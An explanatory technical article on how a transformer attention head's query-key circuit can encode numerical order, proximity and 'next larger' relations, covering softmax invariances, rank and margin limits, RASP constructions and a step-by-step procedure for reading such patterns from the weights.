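# Numerical order and proximity in a transformer's query-key circuit, and how to read them from the weights

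## What is a query-key circuit, and what would it mean for it to encode order?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary) and predicts the next token. Most of its parts work on one position in the text at a time, but its attention heads let one position collect information from earlier positions. Each head scores pairs of tokens to determine how much information to collect from each position. It computes these scores using two learned matrices, the query weights and the key weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what a network computes from its parameters, study the product of these two matrices, which they call the query-key circuit, or QK circuit.

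For numbers, the question is whether the query-key product can encode order (3 comes before 7) or proximity (7 is nearer to 8 than to 20). A model that sorts a list or picks out the largest entry needs to encode some such relation somewhere. The QK circuit is the natural place to look because it only compares pairs of tokens.

### From tokens to scores

The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of learned numbers. The rows of the matrix $W_E$ are the embeddings of the whole vocabulary. At each position, the token's embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum to which every later component adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that layers read from and write to, but that does no processing itself. The paper also introduced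 the practice of splitting a head into two circuits.

Each attention head has four matrices. The query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ each turn a residual vector into a much shorter one, whose length $d_{head}$ is often 64 or 128. The value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$ determine what the head passes on.

Call the token at the current position the query token: it is the one that is looking. A key token is any token it may look at, meaning itself or something earlier. With $x_q$ and $x_k$ for their residual vectors, written as rows, the score is

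$$s = \frac{(x_q W_Q)(x_k W_K)^T}{\sqrt{d_{head}}} = \frac{x_q \, (W_Q W_K^T) \, x_k^T}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}$$

Suppose the head dimension is 4, the query vector is (1, 0, 2, 0) and the key vector is (2, 1, 1, 3). Multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the products gives 4, and dividing by the square root of the head dimension gives a score of 2.

Computers use the left-hand form because it takes far less computation. The right-hand form is better for understanding because it shows that the query and key weights affect the scores only through their product. If we multiply $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix and compensate in $W_K$, every score stays the same, so we can learn little from either matrix alone. This kind of expression is called a bilinear form, because the score is linear in each vector when the other is held fixed.

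Putting the embeddings of all tokens on both sides gives every score at once:

$$\text{QK matrix} = \frac{W_E W_Q W_K^T W_E^T}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}$$

A query-key circuit can be written as a square table with one row per query token and one column per key token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to read. A toy model whose vocabulary is 64 numbers has a table of only 4,096 entries, which fits in one picture.

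The table gives the token part of the scores for a head in the first layer, where the residual stream holds little besides the token embedding and, in many models, a position embedding that marks the token's place in the text. Elhage and colleagues show that in later layers, earlier heads have already altered the vectors from which queries and keys are computed, so the table covers only one part of the score. A single head is also not always the right unit to study. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) broke the attention layers of a four-layer language model into simpler pieces and found that the pieces typically span several heads.

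Elhage and colleagues write the product of the query and key weight matrices as $W_Q^T W_K$. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, follow the software library TransformerLens, which stores the matrices transposed, and write $W_Q W_K^T$ for the same quantity. Mixing the conventions usually produces an error message, but if the matrices are square it produces a wrong table without warning. The term "QK circuit" also has two meanings. According to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), a follow-up to the 2021 paper, it originally meant the entire map from tokens to attention, whereas *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses it for the product of the two weight matrices alone. The narrower meaning is more convenient, with "QK matrix" for the table over tokens.

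### Softmax, and what it ignores

"Attention weights" can refer to the parameters $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which are fixed after training, to the scores, or, most often, to the shares adding up to one that the head computes from those scores. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses the term in this last sense. "Attention pattern" is a clearer name for the shares, and leaves "weights" for the parameters. Anyone can compute the QK matrix from the parameters without running the model on any text, but an attention pattern exists only for a particular input, because the share that 8 receives depends on the other tokens in that input.

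The function that turns scores into shares is softmax. For one query with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, key $j$ receives

$$A_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

Scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 become shares of about 3%, 9%, 24% and 64%. Now add the same constant $c$ to every score of that query:

$$\frac{e^{s_j + c}}{\sum_i e^{s_i + c}} = \frac{e^c \, e^{s_j}}{e^c \sum_i e^{s_i}} = A_j$$

Adding the same constant to every score leaves the attention pattern unchanged, so scores of 100, 101, 102 and 103 give the same pattern as 0, 1, 2 and 3. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) states as a theorem that attention depends only on the differences between scores. Doubling the scores in the example does change the pattern, raising the top share from 64% to about 86%. A head can therefore rank the keys correctly and still spread its attention widely if their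 scores are close together.

A single entry of the QK matrix therefore cannot be interpreted by itself. A score of 5 may be the highest in one row and the lowest in the next. Elhage and colleagues note that QK entries are not comparable between different queries and that there is no clearly right way to normalise them. Subtracting each row's mean (row centring) at least removes the part that softmax discards.

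The same fact explains why, of the constant bias terms that many models add to their queries and keys, only the query bias affects attention. A constant added to every key vector shifts all the scores of a given query equally. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, prove that this bias is redundant and confirm in experiments that models can do without it. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) shows that a constant added to the query vectors contributes a term that depends only on the key's content. This term would be one simple way for a head to favour large numbers whatever the query.

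### Number tokens start out as arbitrary labels

In a transformer with a separate token for each number, "7" and "8" start as two rows of $W_E$, usually filled with random values, and nothing in the rows marks 8 as larger. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on arithmetic under these conditions, with each number as an abstract symbol. They point out that addition modulo 96 and multiplication modulo 97 (leaving out zero) are therefore the same task for the network, up to a renaming of the symbols.

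The usual training objective, cross-entropy, does not supply the order either. It rewards probability on the correct token and, as *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) notes, treats all wrong numbers as equally wrong. If the answer is 7, a guess of 8 is penalised as much as a guess of 20. Researchers who want nearness to count have to add it explicitly. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) describes one way to do this, the Number Token Loss, which penalises the numerical distance between prediction and truth.

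Any information about order therefore has to come from the training data. In lists sorted in ascending order, 8 can follow 7 but never 20, and a network has to learn this to predict such lists well. *From Pixels to Feelings* (2025) argues that because numbers enter as discrete tokens, a language model has no explicit understanding of their order or distance. This seems right about a model before training, but too strong as a claim about every trained model. Power and colleagues plotted the learned output weights of a network trained on modular addition and found the numbers arranged along lines, with each step along a line adding 8.

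A diagonal band in a plot of a QK matrix is visible because the researcher put the rows and columns in numerical order. Shuffling them would scatter its entries across the plot without changing the model.

### Three patterns of scores

The examples below show which patterns in the table would count as order. They use four number tokens, 3, 7, 8 and 20, with queries down the side and keys along the top. The scores are illustrative.

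An order signal is a set of scores that rise or fall steadily with the numerical value of the key. In its pure form the query makes no difference:

| Query | Key 3 | Key 7 | Key 8 | Key 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 20 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 20 |
| 8 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 20 |
| 20 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 20 |

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and the models learned query-key circuits that encode order. The attention score rose by about 1.24 on average each time the key number increased by one, almost regardless of the query. After softmax, each number therefore gets about 3.4 times the attention of the number just below it, and around forty times that of the number three below it.

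A proximity signal depends on the distance between the values of query and key. Here the score is minus that distance:

| Query | Key 3 | Key 7 | Key 8 | Key 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −4 | −5 | −17 |
| 7 | −4 | 0 | −1 | −13 |
| 8 | −5 | −1 | 0 | −12 |
| 20 | −17 | −13 | −12 | 0 |

A head with these scores encodes how close a key is to the query but not which is larger, so for a query of 7, the keys 6 and 8 would score the same. This pattern is easy to mistake for an order signal if one looks at too few rows. Adding 20 to each entry in the bottom row, which doesn't change the softmax output, gives 3, 7, 8, 20, the same row as in the first table. Only queries from the middle of the range, with keys on both sides, can be used to distinguish proximity from order.

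In the next-larger pattern, scores are highest for the smallest available key above the query. The table below keeps the distance rule for larger keys and gives every other key a score of −20:

| Query | Key 3 | Key 7 | Key 8 | Key 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −20 | −4 | −5 | −17 |
| 7 | −20 | −20 | −1 | −13 |
| 8 | −20 | −20 | −20 | −12 |
| 20 | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 |

Where a query attends depends on which numbers are available in the list. When all four numbers are present, a query of 3 gives about 73% of its attention to 7 and most of the rest to 8, because their scores differ by only 1. If 7 is missing, the same query attends almost entirely to 8, even though no parameter has changed. The query 20 has no larger number in the list, so it spreads its attention evenly.

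A sorting model can use this pattern, since the number to write after 3 is the smallest remaining one above 3. Urdshals and Urdshals describe the pattern in one-layer models, building on an earlier analysis by McDougall. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) report that in some of their trained sorters, a number attends most to its successor and partly to other larger numbers, the same leakage as in the made-up row for 3.

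### The OV circuit: reporting what the head found

*Query-Key and Output-Value Circuits* notes that a head can attend to the right token and still write irrelevant information. The OV circuit, the product $W_V W_O$, determines what the head writes. The head multiplies each attended token's residual vector by this product, weights the results by the attention pattern, and adds the sum to the residual stream at the query's position. At the end of the model, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the residual stream into a score for each possible next token. The full product, $W_E W_V W_O W_U$, is a second table over the vocabulary, in which each entry measures how much attending to one token raises or lowers the output score of another. Large positive values on the diagonal mean that the head copies, so attending to 20 makes the model more likely to output 20. Gross and colleagues found such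 a diagonal in their models, and together with the order signal it explains how the models find a maximum. A negative diagonal means that the head suppresses whatever it attends to, and Urdshals and Urdshals found heads of this type in some of their sorting models.

Elhage and colleagues point out that once the attention pattern is fixed, an attended token's effect on the output depends only on that token, not on the query. A single head therefore cannot compare 7 with 8 in its OV circuit, and any comparison must happen in the attention scores, which the QK circuit computes.

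## Can a query-key score express "larger than", "close to" and "next larger"?

Because a head multiplies its query and key vectors entry by entry, its score for a query token of value $q$ and a key token of value $k$ is a sum of products:

$$s(q,k) = u_1(q)\,v_1(k) + u_2(q)\,v_2(k) + \dots + u_r(q)\,v_r(k)$$

The head computes each number $u_i(q)$ from the query token and each number $v_i(k)$ from the key token. The rank of the QK matrix is the smallest number of terms needed to reproduce the matrix, and it can't exceed the head's dimension. *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2024) notes that this dimension has stayed small, although the embedding width has grown from 512 in the original transformer to 8,192 in LLaMA.

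If the embeddings of the number tokens are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), the weights can assign any value to each token, so $u$ and $v$ can be any functions, such as $k^2$ or $4^{-k}$. If there are more number tokens than embedding dimensions, fewer functions are possible.

Low rank limits what a query-key score can express. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) recounts that some earlier forms of attention used a full square matrix between query and key. The product of two narrow matrices that replaced it takes less compute, but it cannot represent even the plain dot product of two full embeddings. The paper shows that attention fails at one regression task unless the head dimension is close to the input dimension.

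Comparing numbers takes far fewer terms than that. The constructions below are elementary algebra, and only those credited to a named work come from a published paper.

### Larger than

The pure order signal, $s = k$, has one term, so its rank is one.

Given the same keys, a score of $k - q$ produces the same attention pattern for every query. The score is positive if the key is larger than the query and negative if it is smaller, but $-q$ is the same for every key in a row, so softmax cancels it. With keys 3, 7, 8 and 20, a query of 7 gets scores of −4, 0, 1 and 13. These produce the same attention pattern as scores of 3, 7, 8 and 20, so the head attends to 20 whether the query is 3 or 7.

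The same happens with any score of the form $f(k) + g(q)$. A query can change which key scores highest only through a term that multiplies a function of the query by a function of the key.

*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) studies search engines that match queries to documents by dot product. It defines the row-wise order-preserving rank of a table as the smallest rank of any table that keeps the relative order of the entries in each row. By this measure "larger than" has rank one, because the score $k$ always ranks keys larger than the query ahead of smaller ones. Selecting only the larger keys would still require cutting off the ranking at $q$. The paper has a related definition that allows a separate threshold for each row, but softmax applies no threshold and gives most of the attention to the keys with the highest scores.

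### Close to

A head can express proximity with the negative squared distance:

$$-(k-q)^2 = 2qk - k^2 - q^2$$

The $-q^2$ term does not affect the softmax, so we can drop it and use $2qk - k^2$ as the score. The first term is $2q$ times $k$, and the second is $-1$ times $k^2$. For a query of 7, the keys 3, 7, 8 and 20 score 33, 49, 48 and −120. Subtracting 49 from each gives −16, 0, −1 and −169, the negative squared distances. As the key grows, the first term rises and the second falls, and their sum is highest where the key equals the query.

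The squared-distance score, $-(k-q)^2$, has a low-rank table. The plain-distance score, $-|k-q|$, ranks the keys in the same order, but its table has full rank because of the sharp corner at $k = q$.

Another solution of rank two places the numbers on a circle. If the number $k$ sits at the angle $wk$, its key vector is $(\cos wk, \sin wk)$. The dot product with a query vector of the same form is $\cos(w(k-q))$, which peaks where key and query are equal. If the query weights also rotate the query by the angle $w\delta$, the score becomes

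$$\cos\big(w(k-q-\delta)\big)$$

and the peak moves to the key that is $\delta$ above the query. With $\delta = 1$, each number attends most to its successor. The embeddings stay as they were, since the rotation is part of the query-key product. Researchers have found rotated curves of this sort in a language model that keeps track of character counts.

The circle has to be large enough that the numbers do not wrap around. For the numbers 0 to 63, setting $w = \pi/64$ keeps every pair within half a turn. The peak then exceeds its neighbour by only $1 - \cos(\pi/64)$, about 0.0012, so the head has to multiply its scores by about 830 to get a margin of one.

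Amsel and colleagues prove that low-rank heads are bad at finding nearest neighbours in general, which seems to contradict this. In their task, the layer receives a source point and several target points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions and must return the closest target. A single full-rank head can do this to any accuracy, with the identity matrix as its query-key product. With heads of rank $r$, the number of heads must grow roughly as $(d/r)^{1/\epsilon}$ to reach a relative error of $\epsilon$, and at high accuracy it grows exponentially with the dimension. This holds even for two target points. With a second, nonlinear layer, polynomially many heads are enough, at least on short inputs. In their experiments on standard transformers, even replacing one full-rank head with two heads of half the rank made the task much harder to learn.

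However, the theorem concerns points spread evenly over all $d$ dimensions. Numbers on a line or a circle use only one or two dimensions, so two terms are enough. The theorem would matter for a head that had to match numbers and many unrelated properties at once.

### Next larger

One obvious attempt at the next-larger pattern is to shift the proximity peak upwards, for example with the score $-(k-q-1.5)^2$, which still has rank two after dropping the row constant. Suppose the context contains 3, 5, 7 and 12:

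| Query | Key 3 | Key 5 | Key 7 | Key 12 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −12.25 | −2.25 | −0.25 | −30.25 | 7, correct |
| 7 | −30.25 | −12.25 | −2.25 | −12.25 | 7, should be 12 |

For the query 7, the score peaks at 8.5. Since 7 is closer to 8.5 than 12 is, the head attends to the query's own token.

Changing the offset doesn't help, because no fixed offset handles both small and large gaps. With an offset of $\delta$, the query's own token is at distance $\delta$ from the peak, so a next number at a gap of $g$ scores higher than the query's own token only if $g$ is less than $2\delta$. A gap of 3 therefore needs an offset above 1.5. But if both $q+1$ and $q+2$ are in the list, $q+1$ scores higher than $q+2$ only if the offset is below 1.5. Gatmiry and colleagues found that trained sorters can also fail at unusually small or large gaps.

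A different score of rank two works for every list. Let $n$ be the largest number in the vocabulary and $C$ a constant above 3:

$$s(q,k) = C^{\,n-k}\left(k - q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The bracket is positive for keys above the query and negative for all others, so every larger key beats every smaller or equal one. The factor in front is always positive and shrinks as the key grows, which favours the smaller of the larger keys. To check that it shrinks fast enough, compare a key at distance $d$ above the query with one at distance $d+1$. The ratio of their scores is

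$$C \cdot \frac{d - \tfrac12}{d + \tfrac12}$$

This ratio is smallest at $d = 1$, where it equals $C/3$. If $C$ is above 3, the score falls with every step upwards, so the nearest larger key scores highest whichever numbers are in the list.

Multiplying out the bracket shows the two terms:

$$s(q,k) = \left(k - \tfrac12\right)C^{\,n-k} \;-\; q\,C^{\,n-k}$$

Softmax can't cancel $q$ here, because it multiplies a quantity that varies with the key. With $C = 4$ and $n = 12$, the scores for the same context are:

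| Query | Key 3 | Key 5 | Key 7 | Key 12 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −131,072 | 24,576 | 3,584 | 8.5 | 5 |
| 5 | −655,360 | −8,192 | 1,536 | 6.5 | 7 |
| 7 | −1,179,648 | −40,960 | −512 | 4.5 | 12 |
| 12 | −2,490,368 | −122,880 | −5,632 | −0.5 | 12 (no larger key) |

All the picks are right, and the query 12, which has nothing above it, attends to itself.

The problem is that the scores grow exponentially with the size of the vocabulary. Over the vocabulary 1 to $n$, the largest absolute score is $C^{n-1}(n - \tfrac12)$. With $C = 4$, this is about 48 million for 12 numbers and about $5 \times 10^{39}$ for 64 numbers, which is more than a 32-bit floating-point number can hold. The smallest margin between the right key and any other key is only $(C-3)/2$, which is 0.5 when $C = 4$. For example, the query 10 gives key 11 a score of 2 and key 12 a score of 1.5. An error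 that is negligible relative to 48 million would far exceed this margin. Moving $C$ closer to 3 slows the growth but makes the margin even smaller.

So a head with enough rank for the next-larger pattern may still fail to produce it, because it is also limited by vector length and arithmetic precision. The formula is only one rank-two solution, and others might grow more slowly.

Results from retrieval theory describe the same trade between dimension and margin. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) reports a lower bound on the dimension that vectors need for a given margin $m$, measured relative to their length. If each of $n$ keys has to be the top match for some query, the bound is

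$$d \ge \frac{\log n}{\log(1 + 1/m)}$$

For 1,000 keys, a margin of 0.5 requires at least 7 dimensions, and a margin of 0.01 requires at least 2. Amsel and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a rank of about $\log N$ is enough for any sparse attention pattern over $N$ tokens, where each query attends to few keys. The next-larger pattern is sparse, so a head of dimension 64 should be able to express it.

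### Comparisons as a programming operation

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) describes what transformers compute in a small programming language called RASP, which makes comparison a basic operation of attention. RASP's "select" operation takes a list of keys, a list of queries and a comparison such as "<", and returns a table of true and false entries, called a selector. For each query, "aggregate" then averages the values of the selected keys. With keys 0, 1, 2 and queries 1, 2, 3, "<" selects one key for the first query, two for the second and all three for the third. *Tracr* (2023), which turns RASP programs into transformer weights, describes a selector as roughly the counterpart of an attention pattern.

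A selector is an idealised attention pattern, because all selected keys receive equal weight. Weiss and colleagues imagine the scores behind it as strongly negative for unselected pairs and high and similar for selected ones. A selector that uses "<" can mark all larger keys, but it can't pick the smallest of them. Weiss and colleagues note that the best solution to one of their bracket-matching tasks needs a "select-best" operator, which softmax makes possible but RASP lacks.

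*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) uses RASP-L, a variant of RASP that can also take the minimum or maximum over the selected keys. Sorting then needs only one line, which returns the smallest token in the context that is greater than the current one. The paper's appendix shows how a head could do this. Each query becomes a vector with a single 1 in its token's position, and each key becomes a vector that lists the result of comparing it with every possible query. Their dot product is 1 if the comparison holds and 0 if it does not. The head multiplies the dot product by twice the vocabulary size, then adds the key's value to find a maximum or subtracts it to find a minimum.

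For "next larger" with a vocabulary of 12, the score is 24 if the key is larger than the query and 0 otherwise, minus the key's value in both cases. With the keys 3, 5, 7 and 12, the query 7 gives scores of −3, −5, −7 and 12, so 12 correctly scores highest. For the query 5, the key 7 scores highest, at 17.

These scores grow only in proportion to the vocabulary size. With 64 numbers, they stay below 128, while the rank-two formula's scores reach $10^{39}$. But the construction uses one query-key dimension for each token in the vocabulary. A trained head presumably falls between these extremes.

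A model that can express a comparison may not learn it. The RASP program for sorting in Weiss and colleagues predicts a two-layer transformer, but the one-layer transformers they trained on the task also reached about 99% accuracy, with fairly uniform attention. These models probably counted how often each token occurred and built the sorted list from the counts, which is feasible with a small alphabet. When a penalty for deviating from the program's attention patterns was added, training did produce similar patterns.

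In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) bring the language closer to real heads by replacing the true/false table with a table of arbitrary scores, followed by softmax. For a head in the first layer, the table that links query tokens to key tokens is the QK matrix. When they translate a trained model into a program, they try to replace such tables with simple ones, such as "key equals query" or "key equals query minus one". As tables of zeros and ones, both have full or nearly full rank. But a proximity score of rank two, shifted if necessary and scaled up, produces almost the same attention pattern whenever the matching key is present.

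### Selecting every larger key

The RASP selector for "larger than" corresponds to a table with 1 wherever the key is larger than the query and 0 elsewhere. The largest query's row is all zeros. Each of the other rows steps from 0 to 1 in a different place, so none is a linear combination of the others, and the rank is $n - 1$ for $n$ numbers.

Singular values show how well a lower rank could approximate this table. Any table is a sum of rank-one patterns, and the singular values are the strengths of these patterns. The best approximation of rank $r$, in terms of squared error, keeps the $r$ strongest. After row centring, the singular values of the step table are

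$$\frac{1}{2\sin\left(\dfrac{j\pi}{2n}\right)}, \qquad j = 1, \dots, n-1$$

For 64 numbers, the singular values begin at 20.4, 10.2, 6.8 and 5.1, so they fall only about as fast as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Two patterns account for 76% of the table's total squared size, and ten account for 94%. A low-rank approximation mainly loses the sharp edge of each step. At rank $r$, the step becomes a ramp about $n/r$ numbers wide, so keys just above and just below the query get similar scores.

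Without row centring, the strongest pattern is larger because it includes the row averages. *Bounds on the spectrum of nonsingular triangular (0,1)-matrices* (2020) derives the closed form $\tfrac14\csc^2\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{4n+2}\big)$ for a number that bounds the singular values of triangular tables like this one. For a table that marks the keys at or above the query, the square of the largest singular value equals this number exactly, so the singular value itself is close to $2n/\pi$. The theorem by Amsel and colleagues also depends on a step function whose spectrum falls slowly, although in many dimensions.

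Getting only the signs right takes a much lower rank. The sign rank of a table is the smallest rank of any table with the same pattern of positive and negative entries. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (2025) uses a 1985 result that the sign rank is at most one more than the largest number of sign changes in any row. A step changes sign once, so rank two is enough, as in $k - q - \tfrac12$. But correct signs are not enough for attention. Softmax cancels the $-q$, so a head with these scores would again give most of its attention to the largest key.

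Exact zeros and ones, on the other hand, are more than a head needs. Softmax gives the selected keys nearly equal shares if their scores are close together and the other keys are far below them. The following score does this with rank one:

$$s(q,k) = -C^{\,q-k+\frac12} = -\,C^{\,q+\frac12}\cdot C^{-k}$$

With $C = 100$, a query of 5 gives the keys 3, 5, 7 and 12 scores of −100,000, −10, −0.001 and almost exactly 0. After softmax, 7 and 12 each receive half the attention, and 3 and 5 receive almost none. The step is very sharp, but the scores grow exponentially in magnitude with the key's distance below the query. A low-rank head therefore blurs the step only if its scores stay moderate.

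Trained heads seem to make fine distinctions poorly when the vocabulary is large. Gatmiry and colleagues plotted the first layer's scores between the query 250 and each of the 512 numbers in their vocabulary. The curve was noisy, which they attribute to the difficulty of keeping so many tokens in order. They suggest that wider embeddings help because they contain more directions that are nearly perpendicular to each other, which lets a head order the tokens with shorter vectors.

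### How large the margin has to be

Ranking the right key highest is only part of the job. Suppose one key scores $a$ and $n$ competitors each score $b$. Gatmiry and colleagues point out that the top key receives more attention than all its competitors together only if

$$e^a > n\,e^b, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad a - b > \log n$$

They use this to explain why repeated numbers cause problems for minimum-finding models. In the maximum-finding models of Gross and colleagues, attention differs by a factor of 3.4 between neighbouring numbers, so the maximum receives 77% of the attention against a single number just below it. If the other three numbers in the list are all copies of that lower number, the maximum receives 53%.

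A lemma in *Sessa* (2026) shows that the highest-scoring of $n$ keys receives at least $1 - \delta$ of the attention if its score leads every other by at least $\log\frac{n-1}{\delta}$. For a 99% share, this lead is about 7.3 among 16 keys and 11.5 among 1,000. Multiplying queries and keys by the same factor $c$ multiplies every score, and therefore every lead, by $c^2$. In the next-larger formula with $C = 4$ and $n = 12$, the smallest lead is 0.5, so multiplying the scores, which are already huge, by 15 would guarantee the right key at least 99% of the attention.

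The required margin grows slowly, but a trained head's margin doesn't grow with it. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) that if the highest and lowest scores differ by at most $\Delta$, no key among $n$ can receive more than $e^{\Delta}/n$ of the attention. A transformer with a finite vocabulary can only produce scores within some fixed range, at any depth, so each of its softmax heads must spread its attention out if the input is long enough. They also trained a one-head model to find the maximum in sets of up to 16 items. Its attention was sharp on sets of that size, but drifted towards uniform as they repeatedly doubled the set size.

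How soon this matters depends on the range of scores. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues measured an average range of 5.69 across the heads of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. By their bound, a head with that range can give any one token at most about 7% of its attention on an input of this length. Some heads have much wider ranges, up to 14.78, which sets no practical limit at 4,000 tokens.

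Larger weights would widen the range. The paper proves that the range is at most twice the product of four quantities: the largest singular values of the query and key matrices, the length of the query's input vector and the greatest length among the keys' input vectors. Many models normalise these input vectors, so the main way to sharpen a head is to enlarge its weights. The paper warns that large weights encourage overfitting and make the wrong key more likely to score highest. For the same reason, always choosing the top-scoring key in a trained model can reduce its accuracy. The paper proposes adjusting the sharpness of softmax while the model runs.

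*Why Do Accumulated Transformations Extrapolate?* (2026) derives a similar limit from the lengths of the query and key vectors. If these lengths are bounded, nearly all the attention shifts from a fixed set of relevant keys to the many distant ones as the input grows. The argument assumes that the gap between relevant and irrelevant scores does not change with input length, so the paper stresses that it is not a theorem about all trained transformers.

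A list of distinct numbers cannot be longer than the vocabulary, so the margin can be fixed in advance. With a vocabulary of 512 numbers, a margin of 10.9 guarantees that the highest-scoring number gets at least 99% of the attention in any such list. If numbers can repeat, the list can grow without limit, and no fixed margin is enough.

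## How do you read an ordering or a neighbourhood from the weights?

You can test a first-layer head for an order signal, a proximity signal or a next-larger pattern from the parameters alone, because the head's input is little more than token embeddings. The procedure below assumes that each number has its own token. Most of it is ordinary matrix algebra and statistics, not the method of any one paper.

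1. Build the QK matrix and keep only the rows and columns that belong to numbers.
2. Fold in the biases and the layer-norm scale, so that the table holds the scores the head really computes.
3. Centre the rows by subtracting each row's mean.
4. Plot the table with the tokens in numerical order on both axes.
5. Average along the diagonals. All entries on one diagonal share the same difference $k - q$, so the averages show how the score depends on that difference.
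6. Measure how much of the table these averages explain. A high share means that the table has translation symmetry: adding the same amount to query and key leaves the head's preferences unchanged.
7. Compare the two sides of the diagonal. For each distance, subtract the average score of keys that far below the query from the average score of keys that far above it.
8. Take the singular value decomposition, which gives the strength of each rank-one pattern together with a query-side vector and a key-side vector. Plot the key-side vectors against the token values.
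9. Compute the rank correlation between the strongest key-side vector and the token values, and compare it with the correlations after shuffling the labels.

Step 2 is easy to skip, but skipping it can change the answer. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. The gain and bias are the same for all tokens, so you can merge them into the query and key weights and biases. The standard deviation differs from token to token. Dividing by a query's standard deviation rescales a whole row of scores, which only makes that query's attention sharper or flatter. A key's standard deviation rescales a column instead, which can change how a query ranks the keys. Suppose two keys score 12 and 10 before the rescaling, and their embeddings have standard deviations of 2 and 1. Leaving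 biases aside, the scores become 6 and 10.

If the model adds position embeddings, the standard deviation also depends on the token's position, so we have to use a typical value. Urdshals and Urdshals give a formula for their sorting models that contains only the embeddings and the two weight matrices, although their baseline model uses layer normalisation. The query bias also matters, because a table computed without it can leave out an order signal entirely.

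### An example with five tokens

Suppose the score for the numbers 1 to 5 is $k$ plus a row constant, which is 0 for the queries 1, 3 and 5, and 10 for the queries 2 and 4.

| Query | Raw scores for keys 1 to 5 | Centred scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 |
| 4 | 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 |
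| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 |

The head treats even and odd queries the same way, and every query gives key 5 about 64% of its attention. A heat map of the raw scores still shows two bright horizontal stripes, because the row constants account for 92% of the variation in the raw table. Softmax discards all of that variation. The centred heat map shows five identical rows whose scores rise from left to right, which is a ranking of the keys.

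Centring also simplifies the singular value decomposition. In the raw table, the strongest pattern has a strength of 43.1 and a nearly flat key-side vector, running from 0.36 to 0.53. The centred table has only one pattern, with a strength of 7.1 and a key-side vector that rises in equal steps from −0.63 to 0.63.

Step 5 needs more care. In the centred table the average along the diagonal $k - q = d$ is $d/2$, and these averages explain only half of the variation. Yet softmax can't tell a score of $k$ from a score of $k - q$, which depends on nothing but the difference. Centring gave each row a constant that makes its mean zero, while the form $k - q$ needs a different constant in each row. The remedy is to let the rows keep free constants and fit them together with the diagonal profile $f$, by least squares:

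$$s(q,k) \approx r(q) + f(k-q)$$

In the example this gives $f(d) = d$ and explains everything.

### Telling the patterns apart

All three patterns can fit $r(q) + f(k-q)$ perfectly, so a good fit doesn't identify which one is present. A rival fit in which the score depends only on the key helps to distinguish them. The table below shows both fits for the numbers 1 to 5. The proximity pattern has a score of $-(k-q)^2$. The next-larger pattern has a score of $-(k-q)$ for keys larger than the query and −5 for all others. The percentages are shares of the variation left after row centring.

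| Pattern | Explained by the difference | Explained by the key alone | Keys above minus keys below, at distance $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order signal | 100% | 100% | $2d$ |
| Proximity signal | 100% | 15% | 0 |
| Next-larger pattern | 100% | 26% | $5 - d$ |

The last column is step 7. An order signal gives larger keys an advantage that grows with distance. In the next-larger pattern, the advantage is greatest right next to the diagonal and shrinks with distance. A trained head will fit none of these exactly. An order signal that rises in uneven steps fits the key-alone model better than the difference model.

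The forum post *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers* uses a more local measure of translation symmetry. The post gives early results on the sorting models that Urdshals and Urdshals later published. It defines the irregularity of an entry as the difference between the entry and the average of its neighbours. The measure is the irregularity perpendicular to the diagonal minus the irregularity parallel to it, so a table with even stripes along the diagonal scores high. The subtraction keeps a table that is smooth in every direction from scoring high.

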